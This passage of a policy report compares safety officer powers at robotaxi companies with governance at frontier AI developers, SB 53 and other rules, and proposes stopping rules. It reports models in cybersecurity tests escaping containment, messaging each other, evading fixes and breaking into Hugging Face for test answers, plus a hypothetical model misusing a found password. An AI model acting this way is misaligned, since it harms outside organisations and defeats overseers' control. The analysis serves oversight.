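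Britain's Department for Transport also plans to have independent inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame, with a "data-sharing firewall" to prevent the enforcement regulator from obtaining their evidence. It wants the inspectors to promote a "just culture", which in aviation means that people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. If someone makes a statement in response to a notice, the Act generally bars prosecutors from using it against them in a criminal trial, but this protection does not cover trials for the information offences themselves.

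These are good answers to the worry about candour towards the government. They are less reassuring about what employees write to each other, because the firewall covers only what the inspectors collect. The regulator could still demand the same chat messages directly from the company.

The risk that the nominee will be made a scapegoat depends on rules that ministers have not yet written. Requiring an employee's consent to the nomination offers little protection if the employee would lose a promotion by refusing. Ministers could reduce the risk by requiring the nominee to be a senior manager with access to the engineers and the right to hold back an inaccurate report. A nominee with enough standing could also demand these terms before accepting the job.

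Authorities may rarely use the threat of personal punishment. In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission cited a law that lets courts jail a carrier's employees for violations, but it ordered only Cruise itself to appear.

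## What authority safety roles hold at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have put more in writing about their safety roles than Uber or Cruise did. Several publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

Release approval works much the same way for an AI model as for driving software. Withdrawing a model from customers, or stopping a training run or an internal test, is the equivalent of grounding a fleet. The power to stop tests mattered a great deal in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

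### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, the officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The officer also handles employees' reports that the company has broken the policy.

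Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. The officer therefore shares release approval, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto. Waymo also left it unclear whether Mauricio Peña's vote on its Safety Board gave him a veto.

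Anthropic's board usually hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a risk report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

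Suppose the officer believes a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and its safeguards are too easy to bypass. The chief executive replies that a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so holding this one back would protect nobody. Because that reply depends on marginal risk, the decision goes to the board and the Trust. If the chief executive instead argues that the safeguards are good enough, the two of them can decide without the board or the Trust.

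The officer used to have a firmer rule to rely on. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a model that could automate AI research and a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument about the industry as a whole, but the change weakens the officer's position inside the company, because an officer who wants a pause now usually has to persuade the company instead of pointing to a commitment.

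The officer can force one step without anyone else's agreement, which is an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic must get this review if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the officer decides that the public version leaves out too much important information. The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make the same decision. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, according to Anthropic (2026). Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a model's release.

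Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously without going through the officer, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets an update every quarter and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees also see each risk report without redactions and could challenge a misleading one.

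AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. Someone that senior can challenge a chief executive more easily than a mid-level manager can. But a chief science officer's main job is to advance the research, so Kaplan was not a safety officer in the strict sense. Uber's head of operations, who was also its safety manager in 2018, had a similar conflict between two jobs.

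The officer's listed duties do not include stopping a test that is already running or withdrawing a model from customers. The list is not exhaustive, so the officer may be able to do both.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

OpenAI divides these powers among more people. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, assesses how dangerous a model is and recommends safeguards. But under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

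The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major releases and "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". No safety body at Uber or Cruise is known to have had a similar power. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which gives it some independence from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

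But its members are directors, not full-time safety staff, so they depend on employees to tell them about problems. A committee that oversees major releases may also never hear about an internal test. The committee's chairman, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, citing confidentiality.

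OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, whose title suggests a role like that of Anthropic's officer. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new AI laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness as one of seven people or groups who can propose changes to the document, but does not mention any power to approve or stop a model. It includes a promise not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not identify who decides what is acceptable. It refers readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases, and OpenAI was rewriting that older framework in August 2026.

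### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has used councils instead of a single officer. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company had to draw up a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The plan then went for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council. Shane Legg, a company co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council.

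The framework did not specify which council had to approve a particular plan, or who could overrule it. Members of any committee can assume that someone else on it is dealing with a matter, and under this framework a whole council could also assume that another council was.

| Role | Power on paper | Who can overrule it | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Shares release approval with the chief executive | Unclear if the two disagree | Each risk report and decision, usually afterwards |
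| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Company leadership | The committee below oversees leadership's decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay a release | Not public | It is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Can propose changes to the legal framework | Not public | Material changes to that framework |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Approve response plans | Not public | Not public |

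### Pauses and skipped reviews

OpenAI has paused work over safety more than once. In July 2026 it said it had stopped work with an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until its security was stronger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

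OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the critical level. Employees who wanted a pause could cite a rule the company had accepted in advance, which Cruise's safety and engineering teams apparently could not do on October 3, 2023. But OpenAI had just had a serious security incident, so it might have paused without the framework. OpenAI has not said publicly who ordered the pause, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee had asked for it.

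Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that in June 2026 the US government, citing security concerns, forced Anthropic to disable a new model. As with the California DMV's suspension of Cruise, officials took a product out of service after the company had decided it was ready.

Some companies have also reportedly skipped a review or fallen short of their own rules. In the best-known case, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review new models before the public used them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the board had not approved it.

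On paper, the joint board had to approve releases, but Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users without waiting for approval. An approval requirement protects people only if someone checks before launch that approval was given. The case predates both of OpenAI's current frameworks, so it is poor evidence of how the company works today.

In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own framework, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode complained that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting the breach. The allegation is unproven, but unclear criteria make a safety officer's job harder because colleagues who want to release a model can choose the reading that allows it.

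Anthropic has reported smaller lapses. In the first year of its policy, it finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The change may have been sensible, since rushed testing can be worse than late testing, but it also shows how easily a company can relax a voluntary rule after missing it.

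### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report describe several earlier occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

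| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw a model leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the messages or see their significance |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, where models were using a shared server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
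| July 5 | The server had failed, and someone or something had taken control of it | Staff took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, unaware of its own models' involvement |
| July 19 | A new alert at 12:03 UTC pointed to the test | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |
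| July 20 | Evidence linked the test to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| July 25 | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

By then the models had entered Hugging Face's systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 21.

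At Cruise, the people who understood the fault asked two executives to consider stopping, and the executives refused. OpenAI's accounts describe no such refusal. Its responders evidently could stop a test, since they did so within six hours of the July 19 alert. They had a similar opportunity on June 27 but thought stopping was unnecessary. It is unclear whether that decision was theirs, because OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" this, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they "determined" it.

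If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27 until somebody understood the messages, the break-in probably would not have happened. A short stop might have achieved little. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity testing in early July but resumed within days, and by July 8 the models had found another way onto the internet. Whoever approved the restart had fixed the known technical weaknesses without understanding why the models kept working together to get around them. The team that had watched this happen in May might have objected if anyone had asked.

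The role of OpenAI's formal safety bodies is unclear. Staff reported regularly to executives once the company realised what had happened. The investigation and repairs went through its safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. But neither account describes either body ordering a stop or being shown the May and June warnings. Both bodies mainly review models and safeguards, so the power to delay releases was little help in stopping a test that had been running for weeks.

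OpenAI has since changed its incident rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as an automatic grounding would. OpenAI is also working out who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, and it eventually wants software to stop the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person.

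### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

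Anthropic began the review on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, before confirming any of the three cases. It confirmed them on Friday but did not notify Irregular and the affected organisations until Monday, July 27, though an organisation whose passwords had been taken might reasonably have wanted to know sooner. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it disclosed the cases publicly on July 30.

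Stopping everything on the first day was a good decision. Waymo's Field Safety Committee similarly restricted freeway driving before engineers had found every cause. But the first incidents dated from April, and for about three months nobody at Anthropic knew there was a reason to stop the tests, so a power to stop them would have gone unused. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

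Anthropic does not say who ordered the stop, and it mentions neither the Responsible Scaling Officer nor any notice to a government body. Meta disclosed a similar escape within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety officer can therefore argue that releasing a model in breach of the framework could also break the law. The framework must describe how the company governs its safety work, but the law does not require a named safety officer or give anyone the power to stop a model. OpenAI's legal framework assigns compliance in the United States to a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, rather than to a person.

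Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently did not qualify as one. Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The definition of a reportable incident, as enacted, covers loss of control of a model if someone is hurt or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Lawyers could dispute whether the OpenAI models fit that last description.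 LawAI, a research institute, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered a duty to report under the state laws. California's vehicle rules are stricter in this respect because robotaxi companies must report collisions even when nobody is hurt.

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. A wider definition of an incident would help officials learn of near misses, but the public might still not hear of them. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. So are the summaries large developers must send the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* accepts these summaries confidentially. Members of the public can also report incidents under *SB 53*.

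SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

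This definition could leave out employees who notice a danger while doing another job. OpenAI has not described the duties of the team that saw the models' messages in May. If its members were ordinary researchers, SB 53 might not have protected them for raising an alarm. California's general whistleblower law does protect employees who report a suspected violation of the law. The federal vehicle law covers any employee who reports a defect.

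### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of summer 2026. Illinois has passed a similar reporting law, SB 315.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks it independently. They also agree to give these people enough staff, money and information. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight role, which OpenAI has given to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. None of this gives anyone stop authority, but a company that follows the code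 should at least be able to tell an investigator whose job it was to notice a problem.

Signatories must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whereas California usually allows 15. They also promise not to retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about serious risks.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

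The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

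By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during internal tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such escapes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once a model has broken into another company's servers.

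California's legislature examined the OpenAI case at the August hearing. Officials there acknowledged the limits of the state's law, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

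## Proposals for stronger safety roles, tested against the vehicle cases

Safety officers at AI developers have more written powers than their counterparts at Uber or Cruise had, but there is no public example of one using them against a chief executive's wishes. This section roughly tests six proposals for strengthening the role against the vehicle cases by guessing who would have acted differently under each, and how soon.

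### Stop authority for one officer

Giving a single safety officer stop authority would have made the most difference at Cruise. An officer who shared the safety and engineering teams' concern could have grounded the fleet on the morning of October 3, 2023, and Kyle Vogt would then have had to argue for sending the cars back out with the fault unfixed.

Uber is the weaker case, because Eric Meyhofer almost certainly had this power already but ordered no halt after Robbie Miller's email. Waymo's experience suggests that the power need not belong to one person, since a committee restricted the company's freeway driving within a day of the May 2026 incidents.

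Miller wanted to let every employee stop the cars. A single officer with that power is less likely to stop them over a misunderstanding, but may be asleep when a problem arises.

### A reporting line to the board

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The main argument for letting a safety officer report directly to the board is that a board can oversee only what it hears about.

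At Cruise, such an officer could have appealed to General Motors, the majority owner, though it is hard to judge whether GM would have grounded the cars. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both companies, quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's.

Uber's case is evidence against relying on a board in an emergency, because Elaine Herzberg died five days after Miller's email. Directors would have had plenty of time, though, to question why Uber removed the second person from each test car the previous autumn. For urgent problems, the board is more useful for hearing appeals after the vehicles have stopped.

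### An audit team outside the safety team

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends an arrangement that most listed companies already use. The people who build and run the product remain responsible for its risks, and safety staff advise and challenge them. A separate internal audit team checks whether both groups manage risk properly and reports to the board, so the managers it examines do not control what the directors hear. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take concerns to this team.

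Auditors could have found many problems in Uber's Tempe operation, including the nine safety drivers whom managers had kept despite the phone rule. An auditor who watched a random sample of footage in the winter before the crash would probably have found more phone use. The directors could then have asked why each driver was alone.

An audit on October 3 would have done little for Cruise, because the chief executive already knew the essential facts. An audit before the crash might have helped, because an auditor could have asked when staff had last practised the company's plan for serious incidents. Staff abandoned that plan on the night of the crash, and Koopman noticed that the published investigation mentions no training in how to use it.

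Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether its auditors can recognise a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should conduct audits. An annual audit could easily have missed the whole series of events at OpenAI from the first stray messages in May 2026 to the Hugging Face break-in that July.

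### Protected reporting to government

According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed its regulators. If one of them had called California's DMV on October 3, the department might have suspended Cruise's permits well before October 24.

The anonymous letter about Cruise in May 2022 is a less encouraging precedent, because the CPUC approved the company's permit the following month anyway. If an Uber employee had warned Arizona in March 2018, the state would have had no permit to suspend. Legal protection for employees is still worth having, but it prevents harm only when an agency can check the warning quickly and then act on it. A call to the DMV about the dragging would have met both conditions, because the agency could have asked for the full video.

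### Outside evaluators inside the company

In the newest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI developers to give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. Evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

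*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, a limit on AI that improves itself without people, and control over the industry's overall pace.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for evaluators to work inside the company: tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator at Cruise could have been listening at 12:05 p.m. when the engineers described the dragging, and could have told NHTSA and the DMV that afternoon.

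The value of an outside audit depends on what it examines. A German testing company had audited Waymo's approach to its safety case, but Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses. Evaluators also need some influence over decisions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight.

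Anthropic has already had difficulties with confidentiality. In October it began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not supply the missing material because it might help other developers. He accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Because METR has the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know what is missing.

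Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

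### Stopping rules fixed in advance

After Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads while children boarded school buses, Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use in such cases and whether outsiders should have a say. He suggested that states adopt something like the points system for human drivers. Repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop its cars or keep them out of conditions they handle badly. If Texas had set the limit at ten illegal passings, Waymo would have reached it before November 20, 2025, when the school district listed 19.

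Uber's phone policy shows that managers can bend a fixed rule. Somebody also has to decide whether the company has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

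A rule that needs no judgement is harder to bend. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving later models, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). This wait is easy to check, although it may be too short.

### A rule Cruise could have used

Suppose Cruise had adopted this invented rule in September 2023:

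1. Driverless service stops everywhere if a Cruise car seriously injures or kills someone and the software may have caused the injury or made it worse. It does not matter who caused the first collision.
2. If staff cannot rule out the software within six hours of the crash, they must assume it contributed.
3. The safety officer on duty orders the stop, and no executive can lift it for 72 hours.
4. The officer may limit the stop to the conditions in which the fault could recur, or let the cars run with safety drivers.
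5. Driverless service resumes once engineers have explained the fault, people who did not write the fix have tested it, and both the safety officer and the chief executive have signed. If the two disagree, the board decides while the cars stay parked.

By 12:40 p.m. on October 3, Cruise had the facts it needed to apply the rule.

| Question | What Cruise knew | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone seriously injured? | It had raised the crash to its most serious grade at 11:31 p.m. | Yes |
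| Could the software have made the injury worse? | An engineer had reported at 3:45 a.m. that the car moved with the woman underneath | Yes |
| Could other cars do the same? | The same engineer had described pulling over as the "design response" | Yes |
| Was a tested fix ready? | Engineers had not yet produced one | No |

The rule would have grounded the fleet by 3:29 a.m., when the six hours ran out, even if nobody had yet discovered the dragging. The 12:40 meeting would then have been about when to restart. Vogt could have used the cars' overall record to argue for a short stop, and the safety officer could have returned the cars to the road with safety drivers while engineers worked on the pullover feature.

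Because it is easy to write a rule that covers a past crash, a fairer test is how often the rule would have stopped the cars unnecessarily. In August a Cruise car had collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV had asked the company to cut its fleet by half. If that injury was serious, the rule might have grounded the fleet twice in two months. That would have been expensive, though the DMV evidently thought the August crash called for some reduction.

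The rule probably would not have stopped Uber before Herzberg's death, because most of Uber's recorded incidents were other vehicles hitting its test cars from behind. To catch Uber's problems, the rule would also have needed to cover near misses, such as the test car that drove along a pavement.

### The equivalent for an AI model

For an AI model already in use, the rule should not wait for an injury. A developer could adopt this version:

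1. The company restricts a model if it takes a harmful action that no user requested, or gives someone substantial help with a serious attack.
2. If staff cannot establish within six hours that the problem is confined to one customer, they must assume that it affects others.
3. The safety officer turns off the ability involved for every customer and for the company's own staff. If that is not enough, the officer moves everyone to an older model or withdraws the service.
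4. The ability returns under the same conditions as Cruise's cars, after staff have also searched past activity for earlier cases.

Suppose a model handling a company's invoices finds a supplier's password in an email, logs in to the supplier's system and changes a payment record. Six hours after the supplier complains, engineers still cannot explain what the model did, and thousands of other businesses have given the same model access to their email. The safety officer stops it from logging in to outside systems. Customers can still use it to read and draft invoices, so most of their work continues.

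Turning off one ability disrupts customers much less than withdrawing the model, so a cautious officer is more likely to act. But a model that misused a password may also misbehave in ways that this doesn't prevent.

### Where the comparison fails

A company can bring its robotaxis back to the depot within hours, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even faster. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model and try to remove its safeguards. The authority to stop a deployment is then almost useless, so the safety officer's main chance to prevent harm is when deciding whether to approve the release.

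A crash also happens at a specific time and place, and is often caught on video. Harm from a model may be spread across thousands of conversations, or appear months later when someone acts on the model's advice. Schuett notes that dangerous abilities can develop in a model undetected. A stopping rule for AI therefore has to rely more on test results and near misses, which colleagues can dispute more easily than a serious injury.

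Authorities also have less direct control over AI models. The California DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but the state requires no permit to run an AI model. The federal government made Anthropic disable a model in June 2026. The closest equivalent to the DMV's power, though, is in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. Withdrawing a model would not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

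Amodei wants the US government to be able to block both the release of a model and its training or use inside the company. He also wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The blocking power would cover more than the DMV's permits, which do not apply to cars on a private test track. The wider coverage makes sense because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law.

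### Objections and replies

A chief executive who chooses the safety officer can choose someone who will never use the veto. There is no public record of Waymo's Mauricio Peña or Cruise's Steve Kenner using a veto. They may have had no reason to, but the worry is reasonable. Having the board appoint and dismiss the officer would help, but a written rule for when the cars must stop would help more, because even a timid officer would find it awkward to explain why they were still running after the rule required a stop.

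In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) extends this worry to the whole industry, asking whether AI companies should police themselves at all. He points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. Amodei agrees that the public should not rely on self-regulation alone, since a single company that defects could put everyone at risk. Karpf's point is a good reason to distrust a purely voluntary version of any of the six proposals, but a weaker argument against putting them into law.

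Stopping also has drawbacks. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether society should accept cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many more deaths overall. Cruise's own later estimate of the risk makes that question harder to dismiss. Under that estimate, and with the same invented mileage as before, a three-day stop would have had between a 1 in 140 and a 1 in 1,400 chance of preventing another such collision.

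Those odds are low, but Vogt did not have that estimate on October 3, and a few days off the road would have done Cruise little harm compared with the injury another such collision might cause. The objection is much stronger against a stop that lasts for months or covers places where the cars have no known fault.

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but this is a weak objection to turning off one ability of one model for a few days. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay, so a leading developer can evidently wait a couple of months.

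The hardest objection is that a few failures are a biased sample. The Uber and Cruise cases attract attention because somebody was badly hurt, while a safety officer who prevents a crash may leave nothing to investigate. Suppose that 19 of 20 companies give no safety officer stop authority, and three of the 20 have a serious crash. Even if the authority makes no difference, there is an 85% chance that all three crashes happen at companies without it. Someone who studied only the crashes could easily conclude that the missing authority had caused them.

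The cases therefore cannot show how much any of these proposals would reduce accidents, though they can show how particular decisions went wrong. The refusal at Cruise is informative even if it is unusual. To estimate how often stop authority helps, researchers would also need records from companies that had no crash. Regulators could ask every company to report each stop and each refused request, including stops that turned out to be unnecessary.
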